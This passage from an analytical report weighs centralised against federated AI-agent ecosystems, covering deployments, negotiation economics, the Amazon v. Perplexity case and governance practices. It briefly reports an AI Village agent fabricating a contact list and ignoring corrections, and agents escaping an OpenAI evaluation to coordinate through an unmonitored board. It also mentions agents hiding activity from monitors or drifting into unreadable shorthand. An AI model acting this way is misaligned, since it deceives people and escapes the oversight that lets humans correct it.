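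One research team also ran both sides of the market, and no real business risked its money, decided whether to let its agent take part or disputed an order afterwards. A stronger test would let separate companies supply their own agents and set their own limits, and would compare those agents with a good database on products too varied to list in full.

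## What organisations and consumers have deployed

Bansal and colleagues ran every agent in their simulated market themselves. Real deployments can show whether separate companies let their agents deal with each other, but reports of "adoption" often mix routine use with trials and announcements.

In February 2026, the company AI.com advertised during the Super Bowl. Its founder described the product as a secure version of the open-source agent framework OpenClaw that people could use without technical skills. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that visitors to the site could only reserve a username, and suspected that the product didn't exist yet.

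### What companies were using in mid-2026

Reid and colleagues based their account of the market in mid-2026 on conversations with people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups that sell agents. Companies mostly used agents for internal work that somebody could check. Tests can catch many of a coding assistant's mistakes, and an employee can read a research agent's report or look at a personal assistant's booking before relying on it.

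Companies gave much narrower jobs to agents that deal with the public, because a mistake could harm the company's reputation or break a regulator's rules. These agents might extract details from submitted documents or answer customers' questions by following a handbook. Such an agent refuses to answer if it can't find a relevant source.

Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely designed agents to work together, even when they had many. Customer-service systems built in stages often had only one agent active at a time. Coding tools were the exception, because their main agents start worker agents to do parts of a job in parallel. Agents also interacted by accident, for instance when two employees' assistants changed the same calendar. The researchers had not yet found a company that deliberately connected agents from different business functions through explicit protocols.

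These findings support the forecast that most work will go to single agents and, in coding, to teams under one manager. But the sample was small, as Reid and colleagues consulted "a selection" of industry representatives and thank ten people by name. Suppose those ten came from ten companies picked at random, and 5% of all companies connected their agents across departments. There would still be a 60% chance that none of the ten did. Finding no examples would be surprising only if the true share were above about 26%.

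The sample wasn't random either. Insurers and financial companies often work under strict regulation, which probably makes them slower than most companies to connect their agents. The start-ups tend to accept more risk and might have offset this, but most of those known to Reid and colleagues were also selling narrow agents.

A lack of products doesn't explain the result. ServiceNow, for example, offers an orchestrator that coordinates specialist agents across a company's departments. Some companies are still testing more ambitious systems. The Australian telecoms company Telstra has run a trial in which agents detect a network outage and move critical applications to working equipment.

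Companies give their public-facing agents little authority, which may be a more serious obstacle to an ecosystem. Reid and colleagues say it isn't yet clear how flexible, highly autonomous agents would be useful in dealing with outsiders. An agent that can only answer from a handbook can't agree a price or make an exception, so it offers another company's agent little more than a searchable help page would.

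### Agents that deal with other organisations

Some companies do use agents or similar software across organisational boundaries. The table gives examples from Reid and colleagues.

| System | What it does | Who or what is on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| HappyRobot | Negotiates rates and books freight for companies such as DHL, Ryder and Flexport | Carriers, mostly represented by people |
| Pactum | Negotiates with suppliers for Walmart | People |
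| Revionics | Changes retailers' prices many times a day | Competitors' prices and a marketplace's ranking algorithm |
| Tesla's Autobidder | Places market bids for the Hornsdale battery in South Australia | Other bidders in the market |
| Coding agents on open-source projects | Write much of the code for projects such as OpenClaw | Other contributors' agents, through the shared code |

HappyRobot's agents analyse live offers and market data, then negotiate with carriers and arrange bookings by phone and email. This is more than a trial, but only one side is automated. If carriers start using agents too, freight booking will become an example of agents with different owners negotiating. If carriers publish their rates in a form that software can read, HappyRobot's agents could just pick the best one instead of negotiating.

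The pricing and bidding systems already interact with rivals' software at high speed. In online advertising, auctions can finish within milliseconds, and Meta's and Google's systems set bids for advertisers automatically. However, Reid and colleagues note that these systems don't yet use language models or admit customers' own agents. The auctions show that an automated market can have many owners. But because participants only need to exchange bids, the auctions also support the centralised view that a simple interface often makes conversation between agents unnecessary.

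Open-source software development is the best example of federated agents in regular use. OpenClaw's contributors use Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw's own agents to write much of its code. The agents have different owners, and one agent's changes affect the code the others work on. The contributors accept common rules, including the project's licence and review by its maintainers.

This arrangement works without agent cards or negotiation between agents, since the agents get most of the information they need from the shared code. It also relies on rules people developed for working together long before agents existed. Because contributors mostly want the same result and don't have to agree a price, the arrangement is much weaker evidence that a buyer's agent and a seller's agent will work together.

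Banks have tested similar cooperation. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, 13 banks got better at detecting fraud by sharing patterns while keeping their customers' data private. Reid and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that banks want to cooperate in this way. That willingness is a condition for a federated system of agents, not an example of one.

### What A2A's figures count

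A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (August 2026) is more optimistic than the industry consultations. It reported that more than 150 organisations backed A2A and that it was running in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had built support for it into their cloud services. A2A was also joining the Agentic AI Foundation, which already looked after MCP.

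An organisation that backs a standard might use it every day, sell software that supports it, or only endorse it. Support from a cloud provider means its customers can use A2A, though some may never do so. The statement about production is stronger because it refers to actual use, but it would be true even if only one company in each of the three sectors used A2A in production. The announcement doesn't give the number of agents, tasks or users.

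Even a large number of tasks might reveal little about who owns the agents. According to the announcement, ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use A2A to connect workflows across their products. For example, a manufacturer might keep its orders in SAP and its customer records in Salesforce. When a delivery is late, an agent in SAP could use A2A to ask an agent in Salesforce to warn the customer. The agents come from two vendors, but this is a multi-agent system under singular governance because both work for the manufacturer, which can change their permissions or switch them off.

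The announcement recommends A2A for work across "vendor boundaries", which also exist inside a company that buys software from several vendors. All the production use it describes could therefore take place within individual companies. That use would then be compatible with a future in which each company manages its own team of agents and the teams don't deal with each other.

Counting A2A tasks could also miss part of an ecosystem. If a carrier had an agent answer the phone, HappyRobot's agent could negotiate with it without using A2A, possibly without either company realising that two agents were talking. A better measure would count transactions between agents acting for different organisations, whatever channel they used.

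The announcement is better evidence that agents are becoming easier to connect than that people are using those connections. Developers once had to write new code for every pair of agents built on different frameworks, but several popular frameworks now support A2A. Tomašev and colleagues thought a network of agents could grow very quickly once connecting them became easy. The technical work does seem to be getting easier, but deciding whether to trust another company's agent may not be.

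The spread of MCP fits both forecasts even more easily, because an agent needs tools whether or not it works with other agents. For example, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) added support for MCP Apps to a personal agent that can work without other agents.

### Assistants from large companies

Consumers can adopt agents faster than companies because they don't need approval from a risk or compliance department. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in August 2026. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October.

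That is about one in 40 people in the two countries, which is a lot for a product only a few months old. But the figure includes anyone who opened an account, even if they never came back. It also doesn't show how many people let Muse send emails or spend money, which matters more to the dispute than how many have tried it. Meta has an unusual advantage in finding users because an average of 3.64 billion people use its other apps every day.

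OpenAI launched its rival personal agents, Dots, on 29 September, initially only for subscribers paying $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended them to $20 subscribers on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that they are on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise. This makes them available to many employees, some of whom may never use them.

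A dot runs on its own cloud computer and can work around the clock. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, says that dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. The companies behind those apps keep control of their services but don't need to run an agent to take part. This supports the strong form of the centralised forecast, in which one capable agent does the work and other companies supply its tools.

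A dot can also act as an orchestrator that starts separate chats to complete tasks and then reports back, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a newsletter. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that users would soon be able to control several dots. OpenAI also offers specialist dots for organisations, according to its *Introducing dots*. These features increase the number of agents without adding owners.

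OpenAI has cut the cost of Dots by using different models for different work, all of them its own. This is relevant to the argument that expensive models will create a market for specialist agents. In November, OpenAI began sending some tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, which originally ran Dots. Forlini reports that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as Astra on the harder everyday tasks in OpenAI's own test, which includes jobs like ordering groceries and booking classes.

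It is less obvious who controls a dot. Each one acts for its own user, so two users' dots can have conflicting aims. But OpenAI supplies the model, the harness and the computer, and it can change how every dot behaves. The same is true of Meta's Muse. Ten million Muse users would be ten million principals who depend on one supplier. If two of them wanted the same hotel room, their agents could negotiate for it within Meta's systems.

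Personal assistants could also create an ecosystem, even if a few companies supply all of them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television its user bought recently is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, if the user approves, starts a refund request. Today it might fill in a form. If the shop has a customer-service agent, the dot may have to persuade that agent instead. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents have started to use companies' services. The growth of Dots and Muse therefore supports the centralised forecast about who supplies agents, but it may also support the federated forecast about how agents interact.

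### Agents that people run themselves

OpenClaw offers more control to people willing to manage an agent themselves. They can run it on their own computer and choose which model it uses. The developer Peter Steinberger started the project in November 2025 under another name, and it became popular in late January 2026. *Agents Unleashed* reports that it was installed millions of times within days, and that Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines for their agents. Willison recorded 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and 600 contributors by mid-February.

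People star a project to bookmark or endorse it, so stars don't show that anyone is using it. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) reports 4.7 million downloads in one week. One person can download a program several times, so despite the title, the figure may represent fewer than 4.7 million people. That makes it not comparable with Meta's count of people who set up accounts.

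OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* provides a measure of actual work. OpenRouter, a service through which software can use models from many companies, recorded 6.95 trillion tokens for OpenClaw, which had been active there since January 2026 and ranked second among its apps in daily use. This total doesn't show how many people use OpenClaw. It could have come from about 70,000 people using 100 million tokens each, or 7 million using a million each. It also leaves out anyone whose agent connects directly to a model company or runs a model at home.

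OpenRouter counted 390 models in use with OpenClaw, many more than a customer of Dots or Muse gets. This variety makes it easier for users to leave a supplier whose terms they dislike. But the count doesn't show how evenly people use the models, and a few may handle most of the work.

OpenClaw's users mostly have one capable agent each. When an agent checks its owner in for a flight, it uses the airline's website rather than dealing with another agent. OpenClaw is good evidence that people will run agents outside the large companies' products, but weaker evidence that those agents will need to work with one another.

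Large companies have also learned from OpenClaw. Begeek's *Meta ne le cache plus* (2026) reports that Meta acknowledged OpenClaw as a strong inspiration for Muse but maintained that it had built Muse from scratch. Muse came out about nine months after Steinberger began work on OpenClaw. An open project can show what people want, but a company with billions of existing users may be better placed to sell it to them.

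OpenClaw is still active. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes a major update in September, after the launch of Muse, that made the software easier to install and added collaboration features. In November, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) pointed to an interview about the project's efforts to win business customers. Agents from large companies and agents that people run themselves can grow at the same time, at least in a young market.

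### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style social media site whose members are all AI agents, comes closest to a large open environment for agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. The study first appeared in February and was revised in October, so it documents substantial activity but doesn't establish how busy the site is now.

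On average, each active agent wrote about 22 posts and 103 comments, but these averages are misleading because a small number of agents were far more active than the rest. The researchers found the same pattern they would expect in an online community of people, and attention to a post also faded over time in much the same way. One person can run several agents, so the number of agents doesn't show how many people own them.

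Moltbook gives the federated forecast limited support because its agents don't all belong to one organisation. The scale of their activity also suggests that many people will let an agent interact with strangers' agents when they have little to lose. But posting and commenting don't require a contract, a payment or proof that an agent has the authority to make a promise, whereas an agent that buys goods would have to deal with all three.

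## Whether agents of different owners will need to deal with each other

An ecosystem of agents will last only if companies and consumers have a practical reason to have their agents deal with each other. Its advocates mostly point out that people want different things and won't let somebody else's software decide for them. It is less clear that this requires an agent on both sides, and shops may block other companies' agents altogether.

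### Separate interests

A buyer and a supplier are unlikely to share an agent, because a lower price helps the buyer at the supplier's expense. A supplier that let the buyer's agent settle the price would have nobody bargaining for it. Better models give each side more reason to have its own agent. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary research in which the more capable of two negotiating assistants tended to get the better deal for its user.

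Each side also has information it wants to keep from the other. A bearing supplier won't reveal its production costs or spare capacity to an agent that works for the bicycle maker.

Liability is another reason for separate ownership. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so anyone it harms has to look for a person or company behind it. If a sales agent promises delivery by Friday, its owner may have to pay for a delay, so the owner will want to control what the agent can promise.

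*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites an economic theory of ownership that helps explain this. Grossman and Hart argued in 1986 that no contract can cover every situation, and that the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves out. Suppose the bicycle maker lets the supplier's agent manage its stock, under a contract to keep 1,000 bearings on the shelf. If prices are about to rise, the bicycle maker might want to buy early and the supplier might prefer to wait. The contract doesn't cover this, so the supplier decides because it owns the agent.

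These arguments show that the two sides will want to own different software, but the supplier's software doesn't have to be an agent. A price list and an order form also hide the supplier's costs and commit it only to terms it has approved. They may protect its secrets better than an agent would, because no question can extract production costs from a price list that doesn't contain them.

### When a tool is enough

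Suppose the bicycle maker wants 2,000 standard bearings, which the supplier sells to everyone at a fixed price with delivery in a week. The supplier can offer one tool that returns the price and stock level and another that places an order. The buying agent completes the purchase by calling both. A sales agent would only add cost and a chance of error.

A fixed price works less well when the supplier doesn't know how much the customer will pay. Suppose each bearing costs £2.20 to make, and the most the bicycle maker will pay is equally likely to be £2.50 or £3.00. At £2.50, the supplier always makes the sale and earns 30p per bearing. At £3.00, it makes the sale half the time and earns 80p, an average of 40p. A supplier that wants the highest average profit will charge £3.00. If the bicycle maker's limit is really £2.50, the two companies miss a deal on 2,000 bearings that would have gained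 them £600 between them.

Negotiating agents might save that deal, but only if the sales agent can work out the customer's limit. A bicycle maker that could pay £3.00 has an incentive to have its agent say it can't. So the sales agent has to ask for something that only a customer with a tight budget would accept, such as a six-week wait.

The supplier could put this choice on its price list instead, at £2.45 for slow delivery and £3.00 for fast. The richer customer would choose fast delivery and the poorer one slow if waiting cost the richer one more than 55p per bearing and the poorer one less than 5p.

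The revelation principle, a result in economics, generalises this point. Roughly, whatever two self-interested parties can achieve by bargaining, they could also achieve by reporting their private information to a procedure with fixed rules, designed so that neither gains by lying. In theory, a well-designed form could therefore always replace a negotiation, but somebody would have to foresee every term that might matter, and both companies would have to trust whoever runs the procedure.

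A sales agent is more useful for exceptions. Suppose the supplier accepts returns for 30 days, and on day 32 the bicycle maker asks to send back 300 unopened bearings. A returns tool would reject the request. A sales agent might have a record of another customer waiting for those bearings, and agree at once. It can do so because it has information the supplier won't publish and the authority to depart from the usual rules.

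An employee could also handle the request. The case for a sales agent therefore depends on exceptions being too frequent or too urgent for staff, and on companies giving their public-facing agents much more discretion than most do now.

### Transaction costs and the boundary of the firm

Companies will also have less use for each other's agents if they do more of the work themselves. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) draws on Ronald Coase's 1937 explanation of why firms exist. Buying something costs more than its price, because somebody has to find a supplier, agree a contract and check the goods. If these transaction costs are high enough, doing the work in-house is cheaper. *The Agentic Economy* argues that automating search, contracting and monitoring changes which work companies do themselves and which they buy.

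The boundary could move in either direction. Suppose the bicycle maker can build a wheel for £46 plus £4 in management costs, or buy one for £44 plus £10 in transaction costs. It builds its own for £50 rather than buying for £54. If agents cut transaction costs by 80% and change nothing else, a bought wheel costs £46 and the company starts buying. But if agents halve both management and transaction costs, building costs £48 and buying costs £49, so the company keeps building.

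Teams of agents under one manager, like those at Google and Cognition, could make work inside a company much cheaper to coordinate, so cheap agents won't necessarily lead to more trade between companies.

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also to cause congestion and make some prices harder to understand. They say the net effect on people's welfare is an empirical question.

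A surge in requests for quotes could push suppliers to automate. A supplier that receives 20 requests a day and wins five orders can have a person answer every request. If every customer's agent contacts 25 times as many suppliers, the supplier might get 500 requests a day for the same five orders. It would then need either an AI sales agent or a public price list.

If buying agents compare thousands of offers, some sellers may advertise a low price and make up the difference with hidden fees. A price list would then be less useful. A buying agent would have to ask about the fees, and the seller would need some way to answer.

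Shahidi and colleagues also think agents will allow new kinds of market by making it cheaper to find out what people want, verify identities and enforce contracts. This could make it worth negotiating small purchases. Two companies won't spend £300 of staff time to agree special terms that save them £120, but they might if agents could do it for £5. This is probably the best economic argument for having agents on both sides of a deal, although the same fall in costs would let suppliers write longer and more flexible price lists instead of negotiating.

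### Many owners inside a few platforms

Agents with different owners might deal with each other constantly, but only inside a few marketplaces, each run by a large company. Buyers and sellers would have their own agents, and the company running the marketplace would decide which agents could enter, whose offers appeared first and how much commission to charge. Shahidi and colleagues expect outcomes to depend on whether agents operate within platforms or across them.

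Network effects favour large platforms. A marketplace becomes more useful to buyers as more sellers join, and more useful to sellers as more buyers join, so a new rival struggles to attract either group even if it charges less. Agents could weaken this advantage. An agent can easily check ten marketplaces, which would be tedious for a person, so a seller on a small marketplace could still reach plenty of buyers. But this works only if the marketplaces admit agents they don't control.

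Customers may also find it hard to leave the company that supplies their agent. After a year, a personal agent may have a detailed record of its user's preferences, along with saved logins and permission to make certain purchases. Someone who switches to a rival has to rebuild all this unless the old supplier lets them export it. Open standards such as MCP and A2A make it easier to connect a new agent to tools and other agents, but they don't transfer the old agent's memory.

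Control of identity and payment may matter even more. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) lists both among the infrastructure that agents would need to participate independently in markets. A company that controls identity or payment can shut out an agent even if its A2A messages are correctly formatted.

Payment companies might let agents bypass the marketplaces. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) includes protocols from Visa, Mastercard and Stripe in its account of recent progress. If an agent could use one of these to prove to any shop that its user had authorised a purchase, it wouldn't need a separate account with each marketplace. That would make shops more open to agents but give a few payment companies more power.

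Petrova and colleagues also describe earlier attempts to build an open web of agents. Researchers wrote formal standards, known as FIPA, for communication between agents, but these never reached the scale of the open web. A later project, the Semantic Web, aimed to label online information so that software could interpret it. But people struggled to agree on shared vocabularies, and labelling everything took a lot of work. Agents remained mostly in research prototypes and closed systems.

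Petrova and colleagues think the main obstacle was that agents couldn't reason well enough to be very useful. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, and they can also interpret web pages that lack special labels. If agents end up in closed systems again, the reasons are more likely to be commercial than technical.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important legal dispute so far concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

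Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon disputes this and, according to FindLaw, said it worried that Perplexity's assistant would lead to a "degraded shopping experience".

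In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. The judge relied on an earlier case in which Facebook won against a company that helped people use several social networks from one place. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who had entered Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains the court's understanding of the technology:

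1. Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon, as any browser does.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, without contacting Amazon directly.

The US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to a person who accesses a computer without permission. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit took "access" to mean entering the computer system itself. The court held that Perplexity's assistant was a tool and that the user was the person who had entered Amazon's system, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity.

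The judges also worried that a broader reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). In September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity. It had warned in its August opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

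The decision is narrow. The court wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. Ropes & Gray warns that the result might differ for an agent that contacts a shop's servers directly. OpenAI's Dots run on cloud computers rather than their users' machines, so the ruling may protect them less than it protects Comet.

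### From hacking law to contracts

The court also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's personal agent, Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who sent Muse to the store saw a message about a breach of the conditions they had accepted as customers. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relied on contract law. Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, which could matter because the August decision depended on how those servers work.

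Amazon complains that Meta's shopping agent, Muse, doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse couldn't see passwords or payment methods, and it refused to remove Amazon from the service. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

An earlier dispute suggests that a website can use a contract to stop a company from collecting its data, even if a claim under hacking law fails. The company hiQ, which collected public data from LinkedIn, won an appeal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to Ropes & Gray, a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

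Amazon may find it harder to use its terms against the supplier of an agent, because the message shown to Muse's users refers to conditions that Amazon's customers have agreed to. The customers themselves could face claims from Amazon, a possibility that the law professor Eric Goldman raises in comments published with McCarthy's article. Goldman worries that people would have to check whether each website permits what they are doing. He also accepts that websites need some power to keep out hostile traffic, but expects them to claim more than they need.

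Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison has some merit, because a company that supplies agents to millions of people can impose real costs on a shop. But a shopping agent is in some ways more like a friend who collects a customer's dinner, and a restaurant that refuses delivery apps doesn't stop friends from doing that.

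Neither company can be relied on to put the customer first. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a fight over who will control the shopping experience and the relationship with customers. If Perplexity is right, Amazon wants people to see its advertisements. But MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out that users can't see whether a shopping agent has an incentive to promote sponsored products.

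Comet and Muse use the same Amazon website as human customers and don't need an agent on Amazon's side, which supports the view that a counterpart agent is often unnecessary. If people have the right to send an agent anywhere they could shop themselves, one capable agent could do most of their shopping through existing websites. Shops would then have little reason to build sales agents for routine purchases.

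If shops can exclude agents, the companies that supply those agents will have to negotiate for access. A company like Meta has advertising, customers or money to offer in return, but the volunteers behind an open-source agent such as OpenClaw usually don't. Exclusion would favour a few large platforms with agreements between them, even if agents could still technically work anywhere.

### Rules on interoperability

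Governments could require shops to accept agents, much as they have made some other companies open their systems. European payment rules adopted in 2015 require banks to let licensed companies view a customer's account and start payments if the customer agrees. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, as adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to give users, and companies they authorise, real-time access to the data those users generate.

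An agent's supplier might use the Digital Markets Act to obtain a customer's order history from a large marketplace, and the payment rules to pay from the customer's bank account. But neither law gives an agent a general right to place an order in a shop that refuses it. Such a right would need limits, since a shop must be able to stop fraud and excessive traffic.

Ropes & Gray reports growing interest in new US federal and state laws on AI agents. Petrova and colleagues point to an initiative on agent standards at NIST, the US standards agency. A common way for agents to identify themselves would address one of Amazon's complaints about Muse and help shops admit agents they trust. It would also help shops block the rest, which gives agents' suppliers a reason to resist it unless they get a right of access in return.

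## Which arrangement is easier to oversee and hold to account

If the law made shops admit outside agents, shops would have to do business with software they can't inspect, test or switch off. A company that owns every agent in a system can do all three. But it also has power over everyone who relies on the system, and outsiders may have no way to check how it uses that power.

### Four governance practices

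Reid and colleagues, whose framework sorts deployments into singular, federated and open tiers, look at four practices that become harder when agents interact:

- **Attribution** is working out which agent caused an outcome and who is responsible for that agent.
- **Authorisation** is making sure that each agent acts only with its principal's permission.
- **Oversight** is keeping agents' activity visible to people who can understand it and step in.
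- **Evaluation** is testing whether a system is fit for use, both before and after release.

| Practice | One owner (singular) | Several owners under shared rules (federated) | No common authority (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The owner can log every step and link each agent to an employee | Each company has only its own logs unless the group sets up a shared one | Many agents have no identity that others can verify |
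| Authorisation | The owner can withdraw a permission from any agent | A company can't cancel a deal alone once another company has acted on it | An agent that copied itself elsewhere could keep running without any principal |
| Oversight | Agents may work faster than staff can check | No company can see patterns that span all of them | Agents may drift into shorthand that people can't read |
| Evaluation | The owner can test the whole system | The companies have to test together | Other agents are unknown, and old tests go out of date |

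Attribution can be difficult even for a single owner. The log may have gaps, or it may be complete but so long that nobody can find the decisive mistake. Sometimes no single mistake was decisive, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better logs don't solve this problem, which Reid and colleagues call "diffuse causation".

In open environments, the more basic problem is that no widely trusted body issues identities to agents. Let's Encrypt largely solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically, but nobody has built an equivalent for agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. If those people owned all the agents, they would have about 88 each on average, and could use some of their agents to recommend others.

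### One mistake in three settings

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on servers. The company meant to set the limit at $10,000, and it corrects its records while the agent is still negotiating. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and it agrees to pay more than $10,000 (say, $15,000).

If the seller is another department of the same company, the mistake is easy to correct. Both agents' logs are in one place, so an automatic check can compare the price with the current limit. An administrator can stop both agents, cancel the transfer and return the money to the buying department's budget.

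In the original example, the seller is an outside supplier in an online marketplace. The buyer can still detect the overspend in its own records and stop its own agent, but the supplier may already have shipped the servers. Only the supplier or the marketplace can halt the order. Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period and having both agents present the terms to their owners before committing. Without these safeguards, the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process, where it may well lose because the supplier did nothing wrong.

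In an open environment, the company may not know who owns the selling agent. It can detect the overspend and prevent another one, but it has no marketplace to freeze the order and no agreed arbitrator. If the seller disappears with the money, the company may lose the full $15,000. Payment networks could reduce this risk. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase, so at least some identifiable companies have a record of it.

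In all three settings, the best protection is to make the agent check its limit again just before it commits. The company can do this alone and needs others' help only if the check fails.

### What a single owner can do

The safety case for central control starts with responsibility, because someone harmed by a company's system can complain to the company without knowing which of its agents made the mistake. The company can also design the system so that shutting down an orchestrator shuts down its subagents.

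A company that runs all the agents itself can test the exact combination it plans to release. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents that have limited powers, then deliberately corrupting a result or delaying a reply to see whether the system stops the fault from spreading. Large systems require many more tests, since ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and each test needs repeating because agents don't behave the same way every time. But a company in a federated system can't run such tests unless the other companies cooperate.

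These powers are useful only if the owner uses them in time. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, agents from several developers share a digital workspace. In 2025, one of them invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, which the agents then treated as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Sage banned the agent that had invented it, but only after that agent had repeatedly spread false information for months.

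A single owner can also fail to notice what its agents are doing. In July 2026, agents escaped from OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation, and *Norms at a Price* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them coordinated through a message board that nobody was monitoring.

### Too much authority in one place

In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) warn that concentrating intelligence in a single agent can make safety problems worse. An agent that chooses among many tools needs a very capable model, which they think is more likely to behave in ways its developers didn't intend. That link is debatable, but an agent with access to a company's email, payments and customer records can do more damage when it goes wrong than an agent with access to only one of them.

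Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to letting one agent plan a task, carry it out and judge the result. Ruan would give these powers to separate bodies, as a constitution separates lawmakers, officials and judges. Ruan's foundation promotes its own blockchain and token for this purpose, so it has a financial interest in the conclusion. But many companies follow the same principle when they don't let the employee who requests a payment also approve it.

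A company can apply the same rule to its own agents by having one request payments and another approve them, so the argument is stronger against a single all-powerful agent than against a single owner.

Separating duties inside a company doesn't restrain the company itself. The owner can rewrite the approving agent's instructions, keep the logs private or release a system that failed its tests.

Ownership also affects how far a fault spreads. If one company supplies agents to ten million people, a bad update could reach all of them on the same day. If a hundred companies supplied 100,000 people each, a bad update from one company would reach only 1% of the users. The single company could also send everyone a correction within hours, so an accidental fault might not last long, but this wouldn't help if the company intended the harm.

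Ecosystems can concentrate power too. Tomašev and colleagues worry that one group of agents could gather enough money and computing power to outcompete the rest and resist restraint. Reid and colleagues describe how this might happen, with more capable agents getting better deals, using the gains to buy computing power, and becoming more capable still. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that whoever captured the market's central monitoring system could disable it or turn it against others.

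### Checks that belong to different owners

The safety case for ecosystems is that no agent needs much authority. Tomašev and colleagues would keep agents that run code apart from agents that handle data, and send any request between them through a monitored gateway. An agent that went wrong could then do only limited harm before it needed something from another agent.

They also suggest that a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI. To oversee a single system, people would have to interpret its internal reasoning, which is hard. In a network, they could regulate the messages and payments between agents. This would be an advantage if the messages stayed readable, but agents may develop more efficient forms of communication that people can't follow. Reid and colleagues note that monitoring can also pressure agents to hide what they are doing.

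A single owner could copy most of this design by giving its agents narrow permissions and isolating them from each other, but it couldn't create a check that it has no power to remove. This is the strongest safety argument for having several owners. For example, if a shopping agent tries to make a suspicious payment, the customer's bank can refuse it even if the agent's supplier objects.

The check is weaker if the bank's fraud detector and the shopping agent make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which Reid and colleagues cite, examined more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Xian and colleagues say that systems of agents are also considerably easier to manipulate than single models, because one defective part can affect the rest. In another experiment that Reid and colleagues cite,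 adding one persuasive adversary to a debate cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Today's open networks also have few of the institutions needed for oversight. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) looked for 64 governance functions in the ecosystem around OpenClaw and found at most 19% of them, with no coordination between those that existed. The percentage is only a rough guide because the list comes from a sociological theory that Ruan chose, but the result is consistent with Reid and colleagues' finding that identity and reputation systems for agents are still immature.

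### Collusion, cascades and many hands

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the failures of groups of agents into three types:

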